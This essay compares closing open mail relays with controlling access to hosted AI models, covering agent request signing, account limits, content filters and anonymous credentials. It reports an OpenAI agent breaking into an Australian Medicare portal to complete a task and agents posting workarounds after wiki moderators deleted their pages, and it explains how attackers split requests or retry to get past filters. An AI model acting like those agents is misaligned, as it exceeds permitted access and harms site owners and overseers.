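An agent is a program in which a model chooses a series of actions, such as opening web pages and filling in forms, to complete a task. Many of these actions are requests to other people's websites. Traffic from AI agents rose 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026, according to DataDome, which sells bot detection (Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*).

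Websites have usually recognized automated visitors by their IP addresses or by the name that a visiting program gives in its request. Any program can give a false name, as a mail server can in its `HELO` greeting, and cloud companies' IP addresses pass from one customer to another. In May 2025 Cloudflare, which handles and protects traffic for many websites, proposed a standard called Web Bot Auth that identifies agents by a cryptographic signature. The current draft is Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. It works as follows:

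1. The agent's operator creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. For each request, the agent uses the private key to make a signature. The signature must cover the website the request is going to, the operator's address for its public key, and the times when the signature was made and will expire.
3. The agent adds three headers to the request. They contain the signature, a list of what it covers, and the operator's address.
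4. The website fetches the public key from that address, unless it has a recent copy, and uses it to check the signature.
5. The website decides whether to answer the request, limit how many more it will accept from this operator, or refuse. If a request has no signature, the website can return an error and ask for one.

A mail domain that signs its messages with DKIM does nearly the same thing. As with mail, a website can judge a domain by its past behavior, but a dishonest operator can register another domain. Meunier and Major accept this and write that the protocol is for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". A valid signature does not show that the agent is harmless or has permission for what it is doing.

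DKIM protects the text of a message, but a Web Bot Auth signature need not cover the contents of a form or even the page requested. Anyone who obtained such a signature could reuse it for other requests to the same website until it expired. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft recommends an expiry limit of 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute.

The website still does not learn who sent the agent. One company can sign for all its customers' agents with the same key. Meunier and Major warn against tying keys to individual people because websites could use them for tracking. If one customer's agent misbehaves, the website can complain to the company or block all the company's agents, including other customers' agents. Amazon plans to give customers of its agent service separate keys, which would let a website block one customer at a time.

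### Few agents sign their requests

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 agents and found that only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome-like browsers and connected from home or local IP addresses, which made them look like human visitors. The developers of 21 agents had not documented whether the agents disclosed by default that they were AI.

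More companies have since started signing their agents' requests. Amazon's service signs its agents' browser traffic. Google signs some requests as an experiment, but advises websites to keep relying mainly on IP addresses. Around October 12, 2026, Meta began signing some requests from its personal assistant, Muse, without announcing it (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*).

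Jérôme Segura of DataDome, who noticed the change, said that Meta signed relatively few of its requests and that websites still needed to recognize agents by technical traits of their browsers. DataDome sells that kind of detection, but *FP-Agent* (2026), a research paper on the same technique, also calls voluntary schemes such as Web Bot Auth ineffective against agents that do not identify themselves.

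The IETF adopted Web Bot Auth as a working draft only in September 2026, so it is early to judge the protocol by how many agents sign their requests. Bulk mailers had years to adopt DKIM voluntarily before Google and Yahoo required it. Shopping agents may adopt signatures sooner, because Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes for agents on the same method.

Websites will find it harder than Gmail did to insist on signatures, because a website that refused all unsigned requests would shut out people using ordinary browsers. Meunier and Major write that a missing signature does not show that a visitor is automated. A website could require signatures only from visitors it had already identified as agents by other means. AkiraBot's operator, who had worked hard to make the program look human, would have left the signature out.

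### The Medicare portal

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to study medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then turned to the Medicare statistics site, which the agency Services Australia runs.

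The agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, other personal information or passwords.

Checking customers' identities would not have prevented this, because OpenAI's own staff were using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Asking about their purpose would probably not have helped either, since research into medical spending is a legitimate reason to use a model. The agent chose to break in to complete the task.

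Safeguards on the agent, live monitoring of its actions, or a repair to the portal might have stopped the breach. OpenAI's security team recorded the incident only in August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On September 10, twelve weeks after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's public address for security tips, and staff found the message almost 36 hours later. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticized both the delay and the way OpenAI had notified the government.

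If OpenAI had signed the agent's requests, Services Australia could have told from its own records which company to call, provided someone there noticed the intrusion. Signatures would also have helped in the United States. In September the research group Transluce reported that agents, apparently from OpenAI, had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. It also found activity on other government websites, some of it "not clearly attributable to OpenAI" (Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*).

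A website may know where an agent comes from and still be unable to stop it. OpenAI agents also used a German wiki as a message board. Fortune (2026) reports that when the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find. The posting stopped abruptly after visitors connected to OpenAI looked at the wiki, and the researchers who investigated concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably shut the agents down.

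## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

People who want AI providers to restrict access can make a good argument from the history of email. Relay owners let strangers use their machines, and some of those strangers harmed people who had no dealings with the owner. Requiring a credential for outbound mail made the relays much harder to abuse and barely inconvenienced honest users, who could still write to anyone. AI providers also let strangers use their machines, and some of those strangers do harm.

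Opponents can reply that hardly anyone still needed open relays when mail operators closed them, while frontier models have many legitimate uses. Spam was profitable only in enormous volumes, but some misuse of a model takes only one session. Many mail operators also acted because other servers were refusing their mail, and AI providers face no equivalent pressure.

Both arguments have some truth in them, because they rest on different features of the two cases:

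| | Open mail relay | Hosted AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | Recipients, and the owner once a spammer finds the relay | Mostly outsiders; sometimes the provider |
| Who pays for the computing | The owner | The misuser, the provider (free use) or the owner of a stolen key |
| Who can see the abuse | Every recipient | The provider, and seldom anyone else |
| Who can refuse it | The owner and every receiving server | The provider |
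| How many operators must act | Hundreds of thousands | A few companies, plus everyone who publishes a comparable model |
| What abusers can use instead | Proxies, infected computers, stolen passwords | Resold access, open-weight models |
| Whether harm grows with volume | Yes, almost in proportion | Yes for spam, no for a single serious attack |

### Costs that fall on other people

Economists call a harm that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, compare insecure computers to air pollution, because people who connect them to the Internet do not bear the full consequences. They write that a system is particularly likely to fail when the person guarding it is not the person who suffers from the failure. They cite the economist Hal Varian, who observed in 2000 that a consumer might well spend $20 to save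 a hard disk, but might not spend it to prevent an attack on someone else. A typical virus at the time used the infected computer to attack some company's website.

The owner of an open relay that spammers had not yet found was in much the same position, because closing it benefited strangers rather than the owner. Blocklists shifted some of the burden of spam back to the owner.

Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Each dollar of revenue cost other people about $100, or more if we include costs outside the United States. Botnets sent much of the spam by then, so the estimate doesn't show how much closing the relays saved. But it suggests that even an expensive, partly effective anti-spam measure could be worthwhile.

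AI misuse also harms outsiders, so the comparison holds in that respect. But there seems to be no similar estimate of what AI misuse costs, and restricting AI models would affect far more honest use. A rule that inconvenienced one honest user in a hundred would be a serious problem for a popular chatbot, though it would have been trivial for relays.

Spammers used open relays without paying the owners, whereas someone who misuses a paid API usually pays the provider. The provider then has a payment record to investigate, but also a small financial reason to keep the customer.

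### Most model output has no outside recipient

The comparison fails most seriously because victims of AI misuse usually cannot punish the provider the way administrators who received spam through a relay could punish its owner, by refusing the relay's mail. When someone asks a model for help with malware, the answer goes back to the person who asked. The victim may later find encrypted files, but cannot tell from them which model, if any, helped write the malware. Even a bank that could prove criminals had used a particular company's model to attack it could not refuse that model's output, because the bank never received any. It could still complain to the provider, sue it or stop buying from it.

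The comparison works better for agents that visit other people's websites, especially agents that sign their requests, because a website can then refuse one company's agents. It works to some extent for model-written spam, because the recipient can refuse the message but usually cannot tell which provider's model wrote it.

Mail operators closed open relays quickly and without a law requiring it, but they were able to penalize one another. Anyone who expects AI providers to act as quickly would have to explain who will penalize the ones that don't.

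### Refusing a request by its content

AI providers have an advantage that partly makes up for this. Relays, open or closed, generally forwarded messages without checking their contents. A model has to process a prompt to answer it, so the provider can refuse a dangerous request no matter who sent it.

Anthropic describes a filter that does this in two stages. First, a probe that needs little computing power screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. If an exchange looks suspicious, a more powerful program examines both the user's messages and the model's answers. An answer can look harmless until you read the question, so checking both makes it easier to spot attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The system adds about 1% to computing costs.

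This system refused 0.05% of real traffic, according to the research paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Some of those refusals were probably mistakes, but all other requests went through without extra effort by the user, whereas an identity check inconveniences everyone who has to take it.

The filter works less well when no single request looks dangerous. Qian points out that somebody can divide a harmful project into innocent-looking steps and send them from different accounts. Clio, an Anthropic system that looks for patterns across conversations, once exposed a network of accounts producing search-engine spam. Such spam is easy to spot because the prompts resemble one another, but the steps of a divided project don't have to be similar. A filter also can't tell an attacker from a defender who sends the same request, so it helps to know who is asking when a request involves hacking.

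Mail operators decided whether to relay a message based on who was connecting, because their relays did not examine its content. AI providers can check both the user and the prompt, which weakens the case for copying the mail operators' solution. It also makes it harder for providers to plead ignorance. A relay's owner could honestly say that he did not know what strangers were sending through his server, whereas an AI provider has the means to find out, unless it has promised a customer not to keep or examine the prompts.

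### What a million spam messages earned

Spam depends heavily on volume. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) collected figures on this by infiltrating Storm, a botnet that was sending spam for an online pharmacy.

Storm's operators used master servers to write the instructions. Some infected computers, called proxies, passed these on to others, called workers, which sent the mail. A new worker first checked whether it could reach a mail server on port 25 and sent no spam if it couldn't, which is what Brazil's block relied on. The researchers infected eight machines of their own, which became proxies. They then altered the instructions passing through these machines so that links in the spam led to a copy of the pharmacy's website they had built. The copy did not take payments or personal details. The researchers counted a sale whenever a visitor reached the purchase page.

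Over 26 days, the workers received instructions to send almost 350 million pharmacy messages. These led to 28 sales worth $2,731.88, or one sale for every 12 million messages. Revenue per million messages was therefore:

$$\frac{\$2{,}731.88}{347.6\ \text{million messages}} \approx \$7.86\ \text{per million}$$

This figure rests on only 28 sales, so chance could easily have moved it. A reasonable range is about $5 to $11. The real pharmacy may have earned less, since some people abandon a purchase at the last step. Kanich and colleagues also warn against applying their results to other campaigns.

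Hiring someone to send a million spam messages cost a little under $80 at the time, about ten times what those messages earned. The researchers concluded that Storm's operators were probably sending the spam for themselves from computers they already controlled, so their main expense was a few programmers. The researchers thought the profit might be thin enough for new defenses to hurt the business.

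Suppose a service closes each account after 10,000 messages and a new account costs the spammer $1. Sending a million messages then takes 100 accounts, so the spammer spends $100 to earn about $8. The spammer loses about $92, even though the service never learns a name. The limit has to apply to the account's whole life, because with a limit of 10,000 a day the spammer could reuse the same 100 accounts the next day.

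The assumed price is somewhat high for an account that needs only a phone number. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (University of Cambridge, 2025) reports that getting a fake account through a text-message check cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the UK in the year to July 2025. At the American price, accounts for a million messages would cost $26, still over three times the $8 revenue. At the British price they would cost $10, which is too close to $8 to be much of a deterrent. The service could make up for cheap accounts by closing each one sooner, after 1,000 messages.

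The example applies directly to a webmail company. It applies to an AI provider only if the spammer needs a separate answer for each recipient, because otherwise the spammer can make one request and send the resulting advertisement to a million people. A paid API also charges for every answer, and even at a hundredth of a cent each, a million answers would cost $100. Spam like Storm's would therefore lose money unless the spammer had a stolen key or free access.

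AkiraBot's operator did ask for a separate message for each of more than 420,000 websites. Under the assumed limit, that would take 42 accounts and cost $42. Pharmacy spam on that scale would earn about $3, but a single business signing up for the search-ranking service might cover the $42. Limits on accounts therefore stop the least profitable spam first, and spammers who choose their targets better may continue.

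### The same account, used once

Now suppose an attacker needs 50 prompts to get a model's help breaking into one company's network. This takes one account, which costs $1. If the provider cut the limit from 10,000 requests per account to 100, the spammer's bill for a million messages would rise to $10,000, but the attacker would still pay $1. Only a limit below 50 would affect the attacker, and it would make the model nearly useless for honest work.

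If an account costs $p$ and allows $k$ requests, each request costs a bulk abuser $p/k$. Bulk abuse is profitable only if the average request earns more than that. In the example, $p/k$ is $0.0001, and one of Storm's messages earned about $0.000008. An attacker who needs only one account pays $p$ once and weighs it against the value of the whole attack.

Raising the price of an account does affect both, but very unequally:

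| Basis for the price | Price of an account | Accounts for a million messages | Account for one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| US text-message check | $0.26 | $26 | $0.26 |
| Assumed above | $1 | $100 | $1 |
| Japanese text-message check | $4.93 | $493 | $4.93 |
| Another person's identity | $30 | $3,000 | $30 |

Text-message checks cost more in Japan partly because of its SIM prices and photo ID rules, according to the University of Cambridge. The last row is a guess based on the black market for Worldcoin iris scans, where Qian reports prices under $30. A complete set of documents and a live selfie may well cost more, but even a $300 price would deter few people planning a serious attack.

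Some providers aim their checks at volume. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Nvidia's framework, which proposes know-your-customer screening for users "with high output needs" and caps on requests. That is sensible against spam, but someone who sends only 50 prompts would never trigger the screening.

However, volume alone doesn't make an abuser sensitive to the price of accounts. The companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude used about 24,000 accounts, which would have cost $720,000 at $30 each. A company developing its own large models could probably afford that. Storm's spam was so vulnerable to added costs because each message earned almost nothing.

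The two kinds of abuse also differ in what a partial success is worth. If a filter stops 90% of spam, recipients get about 90% less of it. Suppose instead that a filter stops 90% of attempts to get help with an attack, and that someone opens a new account after each failure. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

and the 20 accounts cost $20. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that recognizes a request once will probably recognize it again, so the true chance may be much lower. Still, a success rate that would be excellent for a spam filter can be inadequate against an attacker who can keep trying. Here an identity check could help by limiting each person to one account, as OpenAI now does.

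### Fear of getting caught

The main reason someone might hesitate to show a passport is the risk of being traced and punished, which the price of an account doesn't reflect. Suppose an attacker sees a 1% chance that the police will trace the attack through the account, and would pay $500,000 to stay out of prison. The expected cost of using their own name is then $5,000, compared with $1 for the account itself. These numbers are only illustrative. A limit on requests barely affects someone who needs a model once, but the risk of punishment can be as great for one request as for a million.

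This is probably the best argument for identity checks, but closing open relays offers little evidence for or against it. Operators wanted to trace a message to an account so that they could stop the abuse, and they generally did not expect the police to pursue the sender.

The threat works only if somebody notices the attack and connects it with a model, the provider still has its records, and the name on the account belongs to the attacker. Reseller proxies defeat the last condition, because the provider sees only the proxy's account. Agents can also pay people in poorer countries to pass the check, a method Qian describes from informal conversations and desk research. The attacker then risks little, and the person whose face was used may get the blame.

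Many would-be attackers are less careful than that. Some will not know how to get around a check, and others will give up when they face one. Since models can now do much of the technical work, stopping an unskilled person may prevent a serious attack.

It is hard to say how many attacks this would prevent. Using a transfer station takes little technical skill, and unskilled people are probably the easiest for a content filter to stop. If the filter would have refused most of them anyway, the number of people turned away by an added identity check overstates how many attacks it prevents.

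### The least careful provider

Anderson and Moore use a medieval city to explain when one participant's carelessness can undo everyone else's work. If each family guards one stretch of the wall during a siege, the city's safety depends on the laziest and most cowardly family. In a war of attrition, it depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. Adding more families makes the city safer in a war of attrition but less safe in a siege, because a newcomer may be the laziest yet.

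The fight against spam through open relays was mostly one of attrition. Spammers could always find another relay, but each closure removed some capacity, and blocklists steadily made the remaining relays less useful. The same is true of bulk abuse of AI models. If one provider shuts down thousands of fraudulent accounts, their users have to buy more or make do with less, even if other providers do nothing.

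An attacker who needs 50 prompts can look for the least strict provider. If three providers refuse, the fourth may not. How strict the best provider is then matters much less than how strict the worst one is, among those whose models are good enough for the attack.

Supporters of restrictions can point out that only a handful of companies offer the most capable models, and that these companies already exchange information about fraudulent accounts. They could agree on a common standard far more easily than mail administrators could, at least until somebody publishes a comparable model.

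### Open-weight models

Once somebody has downloaded a capable open-weight model, no provider can refuse the requests. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty methods for governing how people use models and found that a major provider already had the basic technology for fifteen of them in commercial use. But these ratings assume that whoever runs the model cooperates and that the user has low or medium capabilities. None of the methods was adequate against a highly capable state running a model for itself. Fine-tuning, or further training, can also remove safeguards that the developer built into the model. (The ratings are mainly one researcher's judgment. A second person checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.)

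People who misuse open-weight models may still depend on somebody else's computers. The largest models need more hardware than most people own, so many users rent it from a cloud company, which could check their identities. Ansari discusses a proposal by Egan and Heim to require such checks for advanced AI development. The checks would be harder to apply to people who only use a finished model, because their requests are small, numerous and often automatic, while the few companies that train large models book long jobs. A group with its own hardware would escape the checks.

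Spammers also had alternatives when the relays closed, so another route does not by itself make a restriction pointless. The restriction's value depends on where abusers go. Spammers moved to infected home computers, which other servers could recognize and refuse. In the Storm study, 81% of the workers that reported on their deliveries appeared on the Composite Blocking List at some point. Most of those were listed before the researchers saw them receive any instructions to send spam.

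In AI, displacement has the opposite effect. Someone who gives up on a hosted model and downloads one moves from a service where the provider can read every prompt to a machine where nobody else can read them. Refusing a determined attacker may therefore remove the provider's only chance to notice the plan. Providers could watch some suspicious accounts instead of closing them at once, but they would have to be very sure that the model was not giving real help in the meantime.

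An attacker denied access to a frontier model still usually ends up with a worse one, about half a year behind in hacking ability. That delay gives defenders time to use the new capability to find and repair flaws first. The benefit is temporary, and it depends on defenders having access and doing the repairs. Closing a mail relay, by contrast, stayed useful for as long as the relay stayed closed.

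### What might push AI providers to act

Legal theorists have long held that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. Anderson and Moore illustrate this with bank cards. US banks had to refund a disputed charge unless they could show that the customer was trying to cheat. British banks generally got away with insisting that their cash machines were secure and the customer must be mistaken. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously and became careless.

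The provider of a hosted model is often best placed to manage the risk of misuse, because it can see requests and refuse them. A customer who leaves an access key in public code may be better placed than the provider to prevent its theft. The developer of an open-weight model can do most to limit misuse before publication and very little afterwards.

Providers need no outside pressure to act against abuse when they are the victims. Anthropic quickly built tools to detect coordinated accounts after other companies used such accounts to copy Claude, which threatened its business. It has a less direct interest in stopping a customer who uses Claude to defraud a stranger. Anthropic may lose some reputation if the public finds out, but the stranger bears most of the loss.

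The law has so far put little pressure on providers over how people use their models. Ansari compares rules from the EU, the UK and a since-revoked US executive order that single out models by the computing power used to train them. None of these thresholds creates a duty based on how much computing power people use to run the finished model.

Governments can still act suddenly, as the US government did in June 2026. Much like the blocklisting of a mail relay, its order interrupted service to Anthropic's legitimate customers until the company made changes. But a relay's owner could usually find and fix the problem without anyone's permission, while Anthropic needed the government's agreement to restore access.

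Public pressure has also grown. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, links it to recent cases in which models appeared to evade human instructions. Those cases concern how models behave on their own, so they give providers more reason to improve training and monitoring than to verify customers' identities.

Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model suggests that a provider may also hold back without an immediate threat. According to Ortutay, Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the delay, and Johnson reports that Amodei might extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Eleven days before the announcement, Anthropic had completed a record stock market listing that raised $81 billion. Shareholders could press the company to be more cautious or less, because a scandal would now cost them a great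 deal, but so would losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

This last danger may help explain why Amodei keeps asking for rules that bind everyone. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he wanted the government to make testing mandatory for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In November he proposed blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A company that already does much of this work would lose less from such rules than its competitors, so the proposals may be self-interested as well as sincere. Under these proposals, government agencies or licensed testers would put pressure on providers before a release. The victims of misuse would still have no way to apply pressure themselves, whereas mail administrators could do so by refusing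 a relay's mail.

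## Controlling access without ending anonymity

The operator of a closed relay could turn strangers away, limit how much each account sent and close an account that sent spam, without checking anyone's legal name. An AI provider that gives an API key to anyone with an email address can do the same. But the account also lets the provider collect everything a customer has asked, and many people would mind that more than giving an email address. Several newer methods let a provider limit each customer's use without being able to connect the customer's requests to each other.

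### Tokens that the issuer cannot recognize

Privacy Pass is a protocol for proving that you have permission to use a service without showing who you are. Mozilla (2026) reports that the protocol's developers created it in 2018 so that users of Tor, a network that hides IP addresses, would face fewer of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

Davidson, Iyengar and Wood (2024), in *The Privacy Pass Architecture*, divide the work between an attester, which checks the user, an issuer, which signs tokens, and the service that accepts them. Suppose an AI provider wants to allow each subscriber 100 requests an hour:

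1. The subscriber logs in. The attester confirms that the account is valid and has not yet had its 100 tokens for this hour.
2. The subscriber's software makes up a long random number for each token and disguises it.
3. The issuer signs the disguised number with its private key and sends it back.
4. The software removes the disguise, which leaves the original number with a valid signature.
5. Later, the software sends a prompt with one token and no account name. The provider checks that the signature is valid and that nobody has used the number before, then runs the model.

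The disguise in steps 2 to 4 is called a blind signature. One of the two versions in the IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols* uses RSA, a long-established signature method. The issuer publishes two numbers, $N$ and $e$, and keeps a third, $d$, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power $e$ and then to the power $d$ gives the original number back, if you keep only the remainder after dividing by $N$. To hide its number $m$, the software picks a random $r$ and sends $m \cdot r^e$. The issuer raises this to the power $d$:

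$$(m \cdot r^e)^d = m^d \cdot r \pmod N$$

The software divides by $r$ and has $m^d$, the issuer's signature on a number the issuer never saw.

You can check this by hand with $N = 33$, $e = 3$ and $d = 7$. Let the token's number be 5 and $r$ be 2. The software sends $5 \times 2^3 = 40$, which leaves 7 after division by 33. The issuer raises 7 to the seventh power, which leaves 28. The software divides by 2 and gets 14, and anyone can confirm that $14^3$ leaves 5. The issuer has seen 7 and 28, while the provider sees 5 and 14. Guessing $r$ doesn't help the issuer, because for every possible token there is some $r$ that would have produced the same 7. (Real keys have more than 600 digits, and the software scrambles the token's number before disguising it.)

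The cryptography does not hide when tokens are collected and spent, or from which IP address. If a subscriber collects tokens at 10:02 and somebody spends one at 10:03 from the same address, the provider can guess that it was the subscriber. Davidson and colleagues therefore consider account checks unsuitable when one company checks the accounts, issues the tokens and accepts them, as an AI provider selling its own tokens would. Subscribers would have to collect tokens well in advance or connect through a service that hides their IP addresses, and an outside company could issue the tokens.

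Privacy Pass already works on a large scale. Apple uses it to control access to Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run some of its AI features, without linking users' requests to their identities.

Tokens preserve the main defense against bulk abuse. Mozilla argues that a website can stop such abuse without knowing who its visitors are, as long as each visitor has a limit tied to something scarce, such as a phone number or a paid subscription. If an account costs $p$ and comes with $k$ tokens, a spammer pays $p/k$ per request, the same as with an ordinary account.

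A provider that accepts anonymous credentials gives up the ability to cut off a particular user. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) points out that a website can refuse an abusive request but cannot cancel the sender's remaining tokens, because it doesn't know which tokens are theirs.

Anonymous Credit Tokens, a newer design under discussion at the IETF, partly solve this. The user holds one credential with a hidden balance. With each request, the user proves that the balance is high enough, and the provider returns a new credential with a lower balance, without learning either balance. The provider can deduct more credits for suspicious requests. If it deducts one credit for an ordinary request and 30 for a suspicious one, a user with 100 credits can make only three suspicious requests. The provider can also decline to return a new credential, which leaves the user with no credits.

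But the provider has to decide this one request at a time, and Cloudflare notes that an attack may become visible only across many requests. A user who loses a credential can also log in and collect another when the next batch is due, because the provider does not know which account to refuse.

### A deposit in place of an account

Privacy Pass still needs somebody to check the user at the start. In *ZK API Usage Credits* (February 2026), Crapis and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed replacing that check with money. Their scheme uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true.

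A user makes up a secret number $k$ and pays a deposit $D$ into a program on a public blockchain. The program adds a scrambled version of $k$ to a list of depositors. The user then numbers their requests 0, 1, 2 and so on. With request number $i$, the user's software sends a proof of two things: that the sender knows the secret behind some entry on the list, without showing which, and that the money is sufficient:

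$$(i + 1) \cdot C_{max} \le D + R$$

Here $C_{max}$ is the most that one request can cost, and $R$ is the total of the user's refunds so far. After answering a request, the provider signs a refund for the difference between $C_{max}$ and the request's actual cost.

For example, suppose the deposit is $100 and a request can cost at most 50 cents. Without refunds, the user could make 200 requests. If each request actually costs 10 cents, refunds raise this to 996. The 40 cents left in the deposit are then too little to cover the maximum price of another request.

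The user must not use the same request number twice. To prevent this, the software calculates a number $a$ from $k$ and $i$, and a number $x$ from the text of the prompt. It sends $x$ and

$$y = k + a \cdot x$$

along with a scrambled version of $a$, which lets the provider recognize a repeated request number. The equation describes a straight line, and $k$ is the height at which it crosses the vertical axis. One point does not fix a line, so an honest request gives nothing away. Two different prompts with the same request number give two points on the same line. If the points are (2, 13) and (5, 22), the line rises by 3 for each step, so it crosses the axis at 7. Now the provider knows the cheat's secret number and can take the deposit.

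Crapis and Buterin also suggest a second deposit, which users could lose for breaking the provider's rules, for instance by asking how to build a weapon. The provider could destroy this money but not keep it, so it would not profit from accusing people falsely. Requests are designed not to reveal which deposit they came from, and the proposal does not explain how the blockchain program would find the right one to destroy.

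If that can be solved, the second deposit would make a single misuse expensive without asking for a name, which limits on requests cannot do. Suppose a filter catches 90% of attempts to get help with an attack, and each attempt is independent. An attacker then fails nine times on average before succeeding. Those failures would cost $9 with $1 accounts, but $4,500 if each one forfeited a $500 deposit.

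Honest users would also lose money to the filter's mistakes. The Anthropic filter that refused 0.05% of real traffic was very accurate, but if a tenth of those refusals were mistakes, a $500 penalty would cost honest users an average of $25 per thousand requests. Providers could therefore use the penalty only for the clearest violations. It would also exclude anyone who cannot spare $500.

People who replied to *ZK API Usage Credits* found other weaknesses. A former Hugging Face engineer warned that a provider could use the length and timing of answers to group one person's requests. According to another reply, the deposit is a public transaction, which somebody could trace to the user through the identity checks at a cryptocurrency exchange. A developer has built a demonstration of most of the scheme, but left out the penalty for reusing a request number because it would make the proofs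 slower.

### A company in the middle

Duck.ai, a chatbot service from the search company DuckDuckGo, hides its users much more simply, by removing the user's IP address and similar details before passing on the prompt. According to DuckDuckGo's *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?*, requests then appear to come from DuckDuckGo rather than from individual users. In December 2026 Duck.ai offered Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna free, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol to subscribers on its most expensive plan. It did not offer Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models.

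Technically this resembles a transfer station, but the AI companies have agreed to it and DuckDuckGo has promised to enforce their rules. DuckDuckGo's *Duck.ai Privacy Policy and Terms of Service* bans automated querying and getting around usage limits, and lets the company suspend people who do either.

DuckDuckGo's *Do any of these providers see my prompts?* confirms that the AI companies still see the prompts, so their content filters work normally. The companies have agreed to delete prompts and answers immediately, but Anthropic may keep chats when necessary to combat malicious use. If one user causes trouble, the AI company can refuse the request, complain to DuckDuckGo, or stop supplying a model, but it cannot ban the user directly. DuckDuckGo does not record chats by default, so it may be unable to tell afterwards who sent a particular prompt.

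Duck.ai goes further with two open-weight models. They run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even its operator cannot read. Nobody at the hosting company can then see either the name or the prompt. That would be a serious gap for a frontier model, but anyone with suitable hardware can already run these two in private. (Uploaded images leave the sealed channel so that another company can check them for child sexual abuse material.)

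A prompt's contents can identify its writer even when the sender's details are hidden. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, using more than 175,000 real conversations. They imagined that people had used a chatbot under their own accounts and then switched to an anonymous service. A program turned each conversation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then matched every anonymous conversation to the most similar earlier one.

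At least one anonymous conversation was linked to the right person for 50 to 75% of programmers with an earlier history, compared with at most about 10% of general chatbot users. There were only about 30 programmers, and they may have been easy to recognize because they kept returning to the same projects. Software that rewrote prompts to disguise their authors made little difference.

Users of anonymous services should find this worrying, but a provider could not safely ban people based on such matches. Pham and colleagues set the program to allow false matches for up to 10% of people with no earlier history, so as many as 100 of every 1,000 newcomers might have a conversation attributed to an existing customer.

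### What the provider loses

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, are unusually frank about the price of anonymity. Their proposal, for bots that visit websites, lets a site limit each bot's requests and admit only bots that meet some condition. It does not let the site ban a particular bot or review its behavior, and it makes patterns of misuse harder to detect. The same exchange applies to people who use a model:

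| Method | What the provider can limit | What it loses | Where the loss matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account under any name | Each account's requests | The customer's legal name | Tracing a serious attack |
| Blind-signed tokens | Each subscriber's requests | Linking requests; canceling unused tokens | Harmful projects split into small steps |
| Credential with a hidden balance | The same, at a higher price for suspicious requests | Linking requests; knowing which account to ban | People who return after each refusal |
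| Deposit with zero-knowledge proofs | Total spending | Linking requests; keeping out anyone who pays again | Well-funded abuse, such as copying a model |
| Intermediary | The intermediary's total traffic | Telling its users apart | Abuse the intermediary overlooks |

The losses from anonymity hardly matter for spam, because a limit on requests is usually enough, but they matter more for the copying of Claude. Anthropic could still have noticed thousands of similar prompts arriving without account names, but it would have had little chance of tracing them to particular companies.

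A filter can examine a 50-prompt conversation as a whole even if every prompt carries a different access token. This is because the model needs the earlier messages to continue the conversation, so the user's software normally resends them with each new prompt. An attacker can avoid this check by starting a new conversation for each step. Ordinary accounts would help the provider connect those steps, unless the attacker also changed accounts.

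### Names for everyone, for some, or for no one

A provider could require identification from every user. This would make it harder to open accounts in bulk and might deter attackers who expect the police to trace them. But the burden would fall mostly on people who had done nothing wrong.

Collections of identity documents attract thieves. In October 2025 the chat company Discord said that an attack on a contractor might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' IDs, submitted in appeals over their age. A provider can reduce this danger by deleting the images after checking them. It could also have an outside company check the documents and issue blind-signed tokens, so that the provider would know each user had been checked but not who they were. That would protect privacy well, but it would remove the threat of being traced, which is the best reason to ask for names.

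A record of prompts is also more dangerous to the person who wrote them when it is tied to their name. Pham and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said of people's most sensitive chats that in a lawsuit "we could be required to produce that". One reply to Crapis and Buterin gives the example of somebody who asks a chatbot about a local restaurant and later about overthrowing the Iranian government. A provider that can connect the two questions knows roughly where to find a dissident. Supporters of checks can answer that most paying customers have already given a card in their own name, but that answer doesn't cover people who use free services because they cannot safely pay.

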